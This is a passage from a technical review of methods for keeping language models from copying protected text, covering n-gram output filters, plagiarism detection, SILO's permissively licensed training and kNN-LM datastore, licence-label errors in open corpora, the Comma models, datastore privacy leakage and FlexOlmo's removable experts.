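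They propose using unseen text of the same kind to decide how strong a match has to be before it counts as evidence of memorization. A filter designer could use the same method to choose n. But although a 50-token match is rarely a coincidence, a filter with n = 50 would let through outputs that copy 98 per cent of a passage.

Other evidence suggests that no single value of n is adequate. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, identified the 50-token sequences in the training data that the models could complete, deleted them, and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. The remaining data often contained near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces, and some sequences were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can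 continue without having seen them. Deleting shorter overlaps as well reduced the figure to about 1 per cent but removed far more text.

A better option is to keep the match long and allow a few differences within it. The OLMo 2 test with up to five edits did this and found almost no matches in Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff. But MemFree can't do this by adding every variant of a passage to its Bloom filter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. A program would instead have to find the likely source and compare the two texts directly, as plagiarism detectors do.

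### What plagiarism detection offers

Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing from plagiarism research, which has long dealt with reordered words, synonyms and paraphrase. The detector in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* by Lee, Le and colleagues (2022) is a typical example. It first uses a search engine to retrieve the ten documents most similar to the suspect text. It then compares the texts sentence by sentence, joins neighbouring matches into longer passages, discards short passages, and labels the rest as verbatim copying, paraphrase or reuse of an idea.

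Such a detector can find a copy with a change in every line, because it doesn't need an unbroken run of matching words. But it misses more as the wording moves further from the source. On a standard test set, Lee and colleagues detected 98.6 per cent of verbatim cases, 72.3 per cent of paraphrases and 41.2 per cent of reused ideas. The detector also needs a passage to compare, and Lee and colleagues ignored any under 150 characters. A system that used it would have to write a passage before checking it, then discard or rewrite any copy, so it would lose MemFree's advantage of correcting one token at a time.

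Plagiarism is also different from copyright infringement. One of the paraphrases the detector flagged stated that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe COVID-19. A scholar should cite a source for that, but copyright doesn't protect facts. It doesn't protect ideas either, yet the detector has a category for copied ideas. A developer who used such a detector as a copyright filter would block much lawful text.

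Software has become better at detecting machine-made paraphrases since then. PAN, a long-running series of tests for text-analysis software, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 with paragraphs that language models had paraphrased. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) calls the 2025 version unrealistic and says that simple comparisons of embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, easily found the replaced paragraphs. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 submissions from six teams clearly beat the baseline systems on the harder 2026 task. These tests measure whether software can find the source of a scientific text, not whether it can tell an author's expression from the facts.

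A developer could instead keep the exact-match filter and remove known differences before matching, for example by ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. This would catch some of the near-copies described above, and ignoring capitals makes few additional harmless phrases match. But MemFree would then push the model to the next most probable variant, perhaps a misspelling or a synonym, and the developer would need another rule. Treating synonyms as equal is riskier because it makes many more ordinary sentences match.

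Ippolito and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of such rules can be complete. They expect a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new kind of near-copy requires a broader definition, and think it will get harder as models become better at rewriting text. The right definition also depends on the material, because renaming every variable in a program doesn't change how it works, whereas changing every noun in a poem leaves little of the original.

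## SILO's trained model: learning only from permissively licensed text (2023)

Unlike MemFree, SILO changes what a model is trained on. Min and colleagues sorted text by legal risk, trained the model's weights only on the low-risk text, and kept the rest for the datastore. They call the trained model the parametric component, and it can also run without the datastore.

SILO divides the text this way because trained weights are hard to correct. If an author objects to a book in the datastore, the operator can delete it, and the book no longer affects any output. It is much harder to remove the influence of a book used in training, or to trace an output to the training texts behind it.

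Other researchers had suggested that low-risk text was too scarce to train on. Min and colleagues found a good deal of it, but most came from a few kinds of writing, and their models did badly on other kinds.

### The Open License Corpus

The training collection, the Open License Corpus (OLC), has 228 billion tokens of mostly English text from 17 sources. Min and colleagues chose the sources by hand and accepted a text only if its metadata clearly stated a licence. They sorted the text into three classes.

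Public domain text (PD) carries no copyright restrictions, for example because the copyright has expired or the creator has waived it. This class consists mainly of court decisions and other legal documents, with some old books from Project Gutenberg, scientific abstracts and a little news.

Permissive software licences (SW), such as MIT, Apache and BSD, allow almost any reuse, usually on condition that copies include the licence. It is debatable whether this condition applies to code used only as training data. Most of the text in the SW class is code from GitHub, but the class also includes chat logs and mathematics problems.

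Attribution licences (BY) require users to credit the creator, and nobody has settled how a language model would do that. On one interpretation, every output would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it. The BY class includes research papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange use a stricter licence, CC BY-SA, which requires anyone who shares an adapted version to offer it on the same terms.

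Min and colleagues treated everything else as high-risk, including text under non-commercial licences and web pages with no clear licence. They built three nested training sets so a developer could choose how much risk to accept. The table compares them with the Pile, which contains a large amount of copyrighted text.

| Kind of text | PD | PDSW | PDSWBY | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 86.2% | 27.2% | 11.9% | 9.3% |
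| Code | 0% | 59.1% | 25.8% | 9.8% |
| Science | 3.8% | 1.2% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Conversation | 0% | 5.9% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Wikipedia | 0% | 0% | 16.2% | 3.7% |
| Books | 9.3% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| News | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | No separate category |
| Unverified web pages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Total tokens | 31.4 billion | 99.6 billion | 228.3 billion | 331.9 billion |

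The full corpus is 31 per cent smaller than the Pile, but its mixture of text is a bigger problem than its size. Law makes up 86 per cent of the PD set, and code makes up 59 per cent of PDSW. All three sets contain the same 2.9 billion tokens of books old enough to be out of copyright in the United States, compared with 47.1 billion tokens of books in the Pile. News accounts for only 0.2 billion tokens.

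### Three models against Pythia

Min and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each of the three sets. They compared these models with Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, by measuring perplexity (lower is better) on 14 kinds of text without a datastore.

| Test text | PD | PDSW | PDSWBY | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents (FreeLaw) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
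| Old books (Gutenberg) | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Code (GitHub) | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News (CC News) | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The PDSW model did about as well as Pythia on legal documents and old books. On news, its perplexity was nearly twice as high, equivalent to choosing among 23 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 12. Its perplexity was also much higher than Pythia's on Amazon reviews.

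New training data helped most when it resembled the test text. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 20.3 to 11.3 once Wikipedia was in the training set. Results on legal documents got slightly worse each time the training set grew, probably because legal text made up a smaller share of it.

To test this pattern, Min and colleagues measured how many single words and word pairs each test domain shared with the most similar part of OLC. This overlap had a correlation of −0.72 with the gap between the PDSW model and Pythia, so the gap tended to be larger where the overlap was smaller. The overlap accounted for about half of the variation in the gap.

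The amount of text matters too. When Min and colleagues removed all source code from the PDSW set, perplexity on philosophy papers rose from 24.2 to 36.4. Code has little in common with philosophy, but it made up more than half of the training data, and they think losing so much text probably caused the increase.

The comparison gives Pythia an advantage because most of the test text comes from sources in the Pile. Some of the PD model's weakness may also come from shorter training, since it trained on only 60 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the PDSW model trained on 250 billion.

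The gap also appeared on practical tasks. Across ten sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the PDSW model averaged 57.0 per cent and Pythia 70.8 per cent. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, the scores were 55.3 and 80.4 per cent. Min and colleagues concluded that permissive text alone was not enough for a generally useful model, and they relied on the datastore to supply the rest.

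### How reliable the licence labels are

The legal argument for SILO depends on whether the text it treats as low-risk actually is. Min and colleagues warn that OLC is not "universally safe-to-use" and advise users to consult a lawyer about each source.

One difficulty is that copyright differs between countries. Some Gutenberg books are in the public domain in the United States but still under copyright elsewhere. Documents by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States, whereas Britain restricts many government works under Crown Copyright, as Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) point out in *The KL3M Data Project*. Copyright records can also be incomplete, even for very old text. In the collection of pre-1918 Polish writing described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the holding libraries mark only 93 per cent of the documents from the Internet Archive as public domain.

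Labels can also be wrong. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work, usually without owning it, under an incorrect licence. Min and colleagues included Hacker News forum comments in OLC as MIT-licensed text, but Kandpal and colleagues say the comments have no open licence. Hacker News was also one of the test domains on which the PDSW model nearly matched Pythia, so that result depends partly on text that may not belong in the corpus.

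A wrong licence label can pass from one dataset to the next. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that one of the model's training datasets was labelled GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use. The dataset was derived from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, whose licence forbids commercial use. In other cases the label is correct but covers less than it seems to. FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, has an open licence as a collection, but the copyright in each page stays with its author.

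Text with a valid licence can also contain protected passages. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a US government publication that quotes a copyrighted book. On the web, a Creative Commons notice may apply only to a photograph, not to the article around it. Wei and colleagues add that a company might pay for a licence to Reddit's posts and still receive posts that infringe someone else's copyright.

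Such cases support Wei and colleagues' objection that a developer can hardly be certain what is in its training text. A mislabelled novel in SILO's training set would end up in the weights, where it is hardest to remove. Even with accurate labels, the model could still reproduce some passages, since models can sometimes complete text that was absent from their training data.

Later projects have responded with stricter checks. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because its licence data was unreliable, and they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons notices, inspected the 1,000 largest sites among the results, and kept only those where the licence covered all the content. They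 still expect that some mislabelled text may have got through. Copyright holders can also change their licences, and the Common Pile's records date from late 2024.

Bommarito and colleagues relied less on labels. They accepted text if it was never copyrighted, had entered the public domain, or had a licence that placed no serious restrictions on training and using a model. This rules out text under CC BY-SA, including Wikipedia. They had asked the Wikimedia Foundation how a developer could comply with the licence, and it said a general notice to customers would not be enough. The same rule would remove about a quarter of OLC's tokens, those from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

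Strict licensing rules exclude a lot of text in other fields too. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) accepted an article only if nothing in its licence statement restricted commercial use or adaptation. If two parts of the statement conflicted, the stricter one applied. Only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles passed. The author also trained a model on all the articles but did not release it because it was unclear whether the model's weights could legally have an open licence.

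These checks probably reduce the number of mislabelled texts, but nobody has shown that they remove all of them. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* summarizes the argument of a critic named Weinberg, who calls a fully cleared open dataset a moving target and doubts that it would give developers the legal certainty they need. Open Future accepts the concern and suggests that lawmakers protect developers from liability for very small infringements.

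### Larger corpora and the Comma models

OLC is now small for a permissively licensed corpus. Kandpal and colleagues compared it with three newer ones by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each. The scores below are averages over seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Corpus | Size | Main contents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 3 TB | Government and legal documents | 34.2 |
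| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | Research papers, code, Wikipedia, law | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | Books, newspapers, government documents, research and code in many languages | 35.7 |
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB, or 1.8 TB after filtering | Code, patents, research papers, web pages and 26 other sources | 39.2 |

The same model scored 38.0 when trained on the Pile and 42.4 when trained on FineWeb. These are averages of the individual test scores; the averages Kandpal and colleagues print are one to two points higher but rank the corpora in the same order. The tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage.

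Much of the Common Pile's lead over OLC probably comes from how Kandpal and colleagues selected and weighted the text. Before filtering, 63 per cent of the text was code and another 13 per cent was patents. The researchers removed most of the code, used only a quarter of the patents, and repeated research papers and other useful sources up to six times.

They then used this mixture to train Comma v0.1-1T, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, compared with 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model, which was the same size and had the same amount of training but wasn't restricted to openly licensed text. Comma's lead comes from two programming tests. On the other nine, Llama averaged 59.9 and Comma 58.9.

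Comma did worst on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, scoring 62.6 against Llama's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which are rare in the Common Pile. News is even rarer, as the openly licensed news sites they found supplied only about 0.04 per cent of Comma's training tokens, even after six repeats. SILO's models had similar trouble with news and informal writing two years earlier.

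A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 (55.8) but behind DeepSeek's first language model (58.8). Kandpal and colleagues did not have enough text for the longer run, so they used the same mixture twice and repeated some sources up to 16 times. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so the model would be more likely to copy an undetected protected passage in one of those sources.

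These results put Comma level with unrestricted models from 2023 and early 2024 that had similar amounts of training. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3 8B averaged 71.3 on the same 11 tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. The Common Pile is too small to provide that many tokens without extreme repetition. The supply of permissively licensed text is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. A method that limits copying has since used TinyComma, a smaller model trained on such text, as its safe model.

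Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, collected about two trillion tokens, including at least ten billion in each of nine languages. They checked old works themselves when they could not rely on a library's guarantee, but took the licences of most research papers from OpenAlex. Bommarito and colleagues had already criticized an earlier release, saying that even a quick look turned up a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) suggests that the Common Pile's checks may protect against wrong licences in a way that Common Corpus's do not.

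The larger of the two models that Langlais and colleagues trained has 1.2 billion parameters. It scored 79.7 per cent on a multilingual grammar test, about the same as Google's similarly sized Gemma 3, which scored 79.9. On two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing would give 50 per cent, it scored 52.6 and 54.1 per cent, while Gemma scored about 59 on both. Langlais and colleagues say that their corpus alone is only large enough to train small models.

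Some newer projects get better results by accepting more legal uncertainty. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, assembled 211 billion tokens, including parts of OLC. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this text did better than those trained on Common Corpus or Comma's training data, and came close to one trained on DCLM, an unrestricted web collection. But their corpus includes government websites with no explicit licence, which they justify as fair use, and a large amount of text generated by other language models.

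Kandpal and colleagues had excluded such generated text. They argue it is not yet clear whether people can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Some of MixtureVitae's advantage also comes from its exercises in mathematics, programming and following instructions, so its average score is weaker evidence for the value of ordinary permissive prose than it appears.

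Developers can also pay for the kinds of text that open sources lack, or ask the owners for permission to use it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the permissively licensed part of the training data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. The rest comes from a private dataset that includes material licensed specifically to the project.

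## SILO's datastore: using high-risk text without training on it (2023)

Min and colleagues used the datastore to improve SILO's predictions on news, novels and other writing that its training text barely covered. They stored such text there and tried two ways of using it. The first, kNN-LM, uses the stored text to directly change the probability of each next token. The second, retrieval in context, uses a search program to add a stored passage to the prompt, as other RAG systems do.

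### kNN-LM, step by step

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced the k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). They reasoned that recognizing that two contexts are alike is easier than knowing what comes next. For example, anyone who reads English can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations, even without knowing the title of any of his novels. A model that recognizes the similarity can look up the next word in stored text.

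To build the datastore, a program runs the model once over the stored text without changing the weights. For every token, it saves the token itself as a value, along with a key that the model computes from the text before the token. The key is a vector, which in SILO is a list of 2,048 numbers. If the model treats two contexts as similar, their vectors are close together.

Generating a token then takes four steps:

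1. The model reads the text so far and computes its own next-token probabilities and a vector for that text.
2. A search program finds the k entries whose keys are nearest to this vector.
3. Each of these neighbours adds weight to its own value, and nearer neighbours add more. Dividing by the total weight gives a second set of next-token probabilities.
4. The program mixes the two sets in fixed proportions.

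In symbols, for a candidate token y:

p_kNN(y) = (Σ exp(−d) over neighbours with value y) / (Σ exp(−d) over all neighbours)

p(y) = λ × p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y)

Here d is a neighbour's distance, p_LM is the model's own probability, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the neighbours count.

Suppose the model is continuing a story in which a character is on the way to the wizards' prison in the Harry Potter novels. The search finds three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, with the values "Azkaban", "prison" and "Azkaban". Their weights are about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so "Azkaban" gets (0.37 + 0.05) / 0.55, or about 0.76, and "prison" gets 0.24. If the model, which never learned the name, gives "Azkaban" a probability of only 0.02 on its own, and the two sources count equally, the datastore raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.39.

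The formula printed in the SILO paper omits the exponential and uses −d as the weight. This must be a misprint, because it would give more distant neighbours larger shares (1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in the example). Min and colleagues write that they follow Khandelwal and colleagues, whose formula has the exponential. The misprint reappears in *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, a later review of this research by Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025).

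The SILO paper also applies λ to the model's probabilities instead of the neighbours', but the values it lists make more sense if λ weights the neighbours' probabilities, as in the formula above. It lists 0.7 for news and clinical notes, where the datastore helped most, and 0.2 for books, where the datastore closed the least of the gap with Pythia.

Comparing a vector with a billion keys for every token would take too long, so SILO uses FAISS, an open-source search library that sorts the keys into 4,096 clusters and normally searches only the eight nearest. It also compresses each key to 64 bytes, so a billion of them fit in about 64 gigabytes.

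### Retrieval in context

Retrieval in context changes only the prompt. Min and colleagues split the stored text into overlapping blocks of 1,024 tokens. They use BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to find the block most similar to the text so far, and they put that block in front of it. If the block mentions Azkaban, the model may pick up the name, depending on how well it uses its prompt.

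This method works with any model, including one that a developer can only reach over the internet, while kNN-LM needs access to the model's vectors and probabilities. It also stores one entry per passage instead of one per token, so searching takes much less computation. But a prompt has room for only a few passages, whereas kNN-LM can draw on thousands of places in the datastore for every token.

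### Results on eight kinds of text

Min and colleagues tested both methods with the PDSW model, which they had trained on public domain text and permissively licensed software. Each kind of test text had its own datastore of similar material, so the model retrieved stored news when it predicted news. The kNN-LM datastores held between 45 million and about a billion tokens. The table gives perplexities, and lower is better.

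| Test text | No datastore | Retrieval in context | kNN-LM | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Research grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
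| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Without a datastore, SILO's average perplexity was 19.0 and Pythia's was 11.3, a gap of 7.7. kNN-LM lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing 91 per cent of the gap. Retrieval in context closed 27 per cent.

The 91 per cent average depends on three domains (news, emails and clinical notes) where SILO outperformed Pythia, which offset shortfalls in the others. With each domain capped at 100 per cent, the average would be 76 per cent. For books, kNN-LM closed only 28 per cent of the gap, the smallest share of any domain, even though copyrighted books are an obvious reason to want such a datastore.

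In this comparison, SILO also has a datastore, while Pythia does not. In a separate test on news, retrieval in context lowered Pythia's perplexity from 10.9 to 8.2 and SILO's from 21.3 to 14.8. Pythia also does better than SILO when both use kNN-LM. The results therefore show that a datastore can make up for much of what a model missed in training, but they do not rule out a further benefit from training on the restricted text.

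Some of the gain probably comes from passages that are nearly identical in the test text and the datastore. Employees forward each other's emails, and news sites repeat the same quotations. In one example from Min and colleagues, the test article and the retrieved article quote the same remarks from a podcast, so the retrieved article supplies the exact next word.

To find the source of the remaining gap, the researchers substituted Pythia for the model in one of its two roles at a time. Perplexity fell much further when Pythia supplied the next-token probabilities than when it supplied the vectors. Apparently, the vectors of a model trained mostly on code and law can capture which news passages are alike even though the model predicts news badly. This helps explain why kNN-LM did better than retrieval in context, which relies on the model's own predictions. The version of retrieval in context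 was also basic. Averaging predictions from ten separate blocks lowered perplexity on news from 14.8 to 13.5, but took ten times as long.

On ten classification tasks, kNN-LM raised SILO's average score from 57.0 to 71.1 per cent, just above Pythia's 70.8. But on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, SILO reached 67.9 per cent, still far below Pythia's 80.4. Its score fell from 56.0 to 55.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

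Part of the improvement may not come from the stored text. Min and colleagues used validation examples to choose the datastore and mixing weight for each task. The kNN-LM version also counted words related to each answer, so a synonym of "great" could count as a positive verdict. The models without a datastore were apparently scored without these related words.

### Size and speed

Larger datastores gave better predictions in every domain, and kNN-LM gained more from the extra text than retrieval in context did. They also made the model slower. Min and colleagues measured both effects on Wikipedia with a single graphics processor:

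| Method | Tokens in datastore | Perplexity | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No datastore | 0 | 19.7 | 1,829 |
| Retrieval in context | 51 million | 19.3 | 813 |
| Retrieval in context | 1.18 billion | 18.9 | 420 |
| kNN-LM | 51 million | 16.8 | 184 |
| kNN-LM | 205 million | 15.7 | 59 |
| kNN-LM | 410 million | 15.0 | 32 |
| kNN-LM, searching half as many clusters | 1.02 billion | 14.2 | 27 |

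With the largest datastore, kNN-LM ran at about a seventieth of the model's normal speed. The test machine had slow disks, so it would probably run faster on other hardware, but Min and colleagues still regard speed as an important problem.

The SILO paper suggests that SILO could catch up with Pythia in the remaining domains if the datastore were larger. On Wikipedia, each doubling of the datastore lowered perplexity by 0.5 to 0.7. At that rate, reaching Pythia's 9.0 would take hundreds of billions of tokens. English Wikipedia contained only about three billion tokens when Khandelwal and colleagues collected it, so nearly all the additional text would have to come from elsewhere, and it would probably help less.

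### Do the gains carry over to useful tasks?

kNN-LM needs a vector for every token, and Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer name searching trillions of vectors as a key obstacle to larger datastores. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used retrieval in context instead. They collected 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and placed the three best-matching passages in the prompt. The table gives the scores of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

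| Test | No datastore | With datastore |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 36.6 | 39.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model with a datastore beat the 13-billion-parameter model without one on the two factual tests, but not on MMLU or MedQA, which require more reasoning.

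In SILO's tests, every domain had its own datastore, but a real operator would not know in advance whether a user wanted news or fiction. Shao and colleagues also found that one broad datastore did about as well as specialized ones, or better, because the search tended to pick passages from the right domain.

They also conclude that the gains in perplexity come mainly from wording that the retrieved passages share with the test text, which makes SILO's results look less impressive. They normally discarded any retrieved passage that shared a run of 32 words with the test text. Perplexity improved much more when they kept such passages, and less when they discarded passages that shared only eight words in a row, although some gain remained even under this strictest rule. This is awkward for copyright because the law protects an author's wording.

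A datastore also cannot make up for a model's poor reasoning. Pythia models stayed close to chance on MMLU and MedQA even with 12 billion parameters and the full datastore, while the better-trained OLMo models improved. This suggests that SILO's approach needs a strong permissively trained model, and SILO's own model was weaker than Pythia. Shao and colleagues tested no models trained only on permissive text, so their results don't show how well a strong model of that kind would work with a datastore.

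Studies of kNN-LM itself have also found limits. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested it on 22 datasets, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and datastores of up to 610 million tokens. kNN-LM improved perplexity and helped with tasks that depend on memory, but it did poorly on reasoning tasks, where many of its correct answers came from chance associations between words. According to *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), the method can make freely written text worse even when it improves perplexity. Many people use language models for this kind of writing, which SILO's tests did not measure.

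The benefit also shrinks as models get better. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), kNN-LM reduced perplexity by 15 per cent for GPT-2 small and by 8 per cent for GPT-2 large, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. SILO might be a partial exception, because a larger model trained on the same permissive text would still have seen few novels and little news.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested a setup similar to SILO's. A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on books. Adding a datastore of books lowered this to 20.5, but a model trained on books reached 11.9.

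### Removing the Harry Potter novels

Once an operator deletes a book's entries from the datastore, no search can return them, so Min and colleagues can guarantee that those entries no longer contribute to any prediction.

To show the effect, they measured SILO's perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, using two datastores of about a billion tokens of books. One included the other six novels and the other included none. The averages were:

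| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, datastore without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, datastore with the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Books by other authors lowered perplexity by 0.9, and the six related novels lowered it by another 3.6. Deleting those novels therefore removed four fifths of the datastore's benefit. Pythia had probably trained on the book being tested, because these copies of the novels came from its training collection, so its figure is not a fair target.

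The tested novel was never in either datastore, so the experiment measures how much related books influence a prediction, not whether SILO copies a book it can look up. In the experiment, the other novels helped the model predict names, spells and phrases that recur in the series. To measure copying, a researcher would have to store the tested novel, prompt the model with passages from it, and compare the output with the original.

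The guarantee applies only to the entries that the operator deletes. A second copy under another file name, a long quotation in a review, or a pirated chapter on a web page would remain until somebody found it. The guarantee also does not cover mislabelled works in SILO's training text.

Deleting all of a book's entries can still leave a trace. FAISS computes its cluster centres from a sample of a million keys, which may include some from the deleted book. The centres only affect which entries the program searches, and rebuilding the index would remove the trace.

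### Tracing a prediction to its source

kNN-LM also makes it possible to calculate how much each stored passage contributed to a token. In the Azkaban example, the nearest neighbour supplied about 86 per cent of the final probability, the third neighbour 12 per cent, and the model's weights the rest. Min and colleagues give a real example in which SILO had to predict "Azkaban" in the sixth Harry Potter novel. The nearest neighbour was a passage in the fourth, where Sirius Black recalls who ordered his imprisonment there.

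"SILO Language Models" proposes that a system could use records of which works contribute to its predictions to display a copyright notice, or to credit or pay an owner each time their work contributes. An owner might then allow a work in a datastore but not in training, since they could later withdraw it from the datastore.

Dividing the credit would be harder in practice. SILO retrieved 4,096 neighbours per token for books and 32,768 for Amazon reviews, so a 100-token passage in the style of a novel would have about 400,000 contributions, most of them tiny. Many would be for words such as "the", which no author owns. Retrieval in context gives a much shorter list, but the list shows only which passage was in the prompt, not which words of the answer depended on it. Neither method traces what the model learned from its training data, which can include text whose licence requires credit.

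### Copying from the datastore

Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not prevent the model from copying text in its datastore. They also write that an operator may still need permission to store a work if attribution isn't enough.

kNN-LM can encourage copying. Suppose the text so far exactly matches a stored passage, so that the passage's key is at distance 0 and has a weight of 1. Two other neighbours at distance 4 have weights of only 0.02 each. The next token of the stored passage then gets 96 per cent of the neighbours' probability. With λ at 0.7, its final probability is at least 0.67, so greedy decoding will choose it. The output now matches the passage for one more token, so the token after that is likely to be copied too.

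In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed that such copying happens in practice. They used GPT-2, with about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron standing in for private data. They generated many texts, kept the 5,000 that looked most like memorized text, and compared each with the most similar email. They counted a text as a good reconstruction if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5. In a separate attack, they tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses.

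| Setup | Perplexity on emails | Personal details extracted | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the emails | 20.6 | 28 | 620 |
| GPT-2 with the emails in a datastore | 18.4 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.1 | 54 | 656 |

The third row is closest to SILO because the model had not trained on the emails and could only look them up. This model reproduced nearly as many emails as the one that had trained on them, and it revealed slightly more personal details. A ROUGE-L score of 0.5 is a loose standard for a match, especially for short emails, but GPT-2 alone produced no matches, so they must have come from the datastore.

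Huang and colleagues stopped the extraction of personal details by replacing them with dummy text in the datastore and in the model's training data. This raised perplexity only slightly, from 16.1 to 16.5. Min and colleagues cite this research as a way to keep SILO from revealing sensitive text. Replacement works for phone numbers because software can recognize them and the rest of an email is still useful without them. In a novel, the protected expression is nearly the whole text, so removing it would leave little to store.

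### Adding a filter to the datastore

An operator could combine SILO with MemFree by building a Bloom filter from the datastore's n-grams. At 9.6 bits per entry, a filter for a billion tokens would take about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for the keys. The program would have to apply the filter after mixing the two sets of probabilities, because either the neighbours or the model could supply a forbidden token. Whenever the operator added a book to the datastore, they would also have to add its n-grams to the filter.

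With n set to 10, SILO could then no longer copy ten consecutive tokens from the datastore. It could still copy nine, change one and continue, as GPT-Neo did in the tests by Ippolito and colleagues. The datastore might make this more likely, because after one changed token the text is still very similar to the stored passage, so the search will probably find that passage again and steer the output back to it.

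The filter would also block many of the long names and standard phrases that a news datastore is meant to supply. It would not stop SILO from retelling a stored novel's plot in new words, and the datastore would still contain a copy of the novel.

kNN-LM does offer a possible way to catch near-copies, because it already searches for similar passages at every token. If the nearest neighbours come from consecutive positions in the same book for 50 tokens, the model is probably copying that book, even if a few words differ. A program could then compare the output with that passage and rewrite it. Retrieval in context makes the comparison even simpler, because the likely source is already in the prompt.

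### FlexOlmo: removable trained modules

In the SILO paper, Min and colleagues suggested that developers could also isolate risky text in separately trained parts of a model. Several of them later joined the team behind *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which trained a separate module, called an expert, for each restricted collection. An operator can switch off any of these experts.

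FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same large blocks of weights, called feedforward networks. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative networks in each layer, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo's owners can train theirs separately:

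1. The developers train a public model and give each data owner a copy.
2. The owner adds an expert that starts as a copy of the public one and trains only this expert on their own text. The rest of the public model stays fixed, so that experts from different owners remain compatible.
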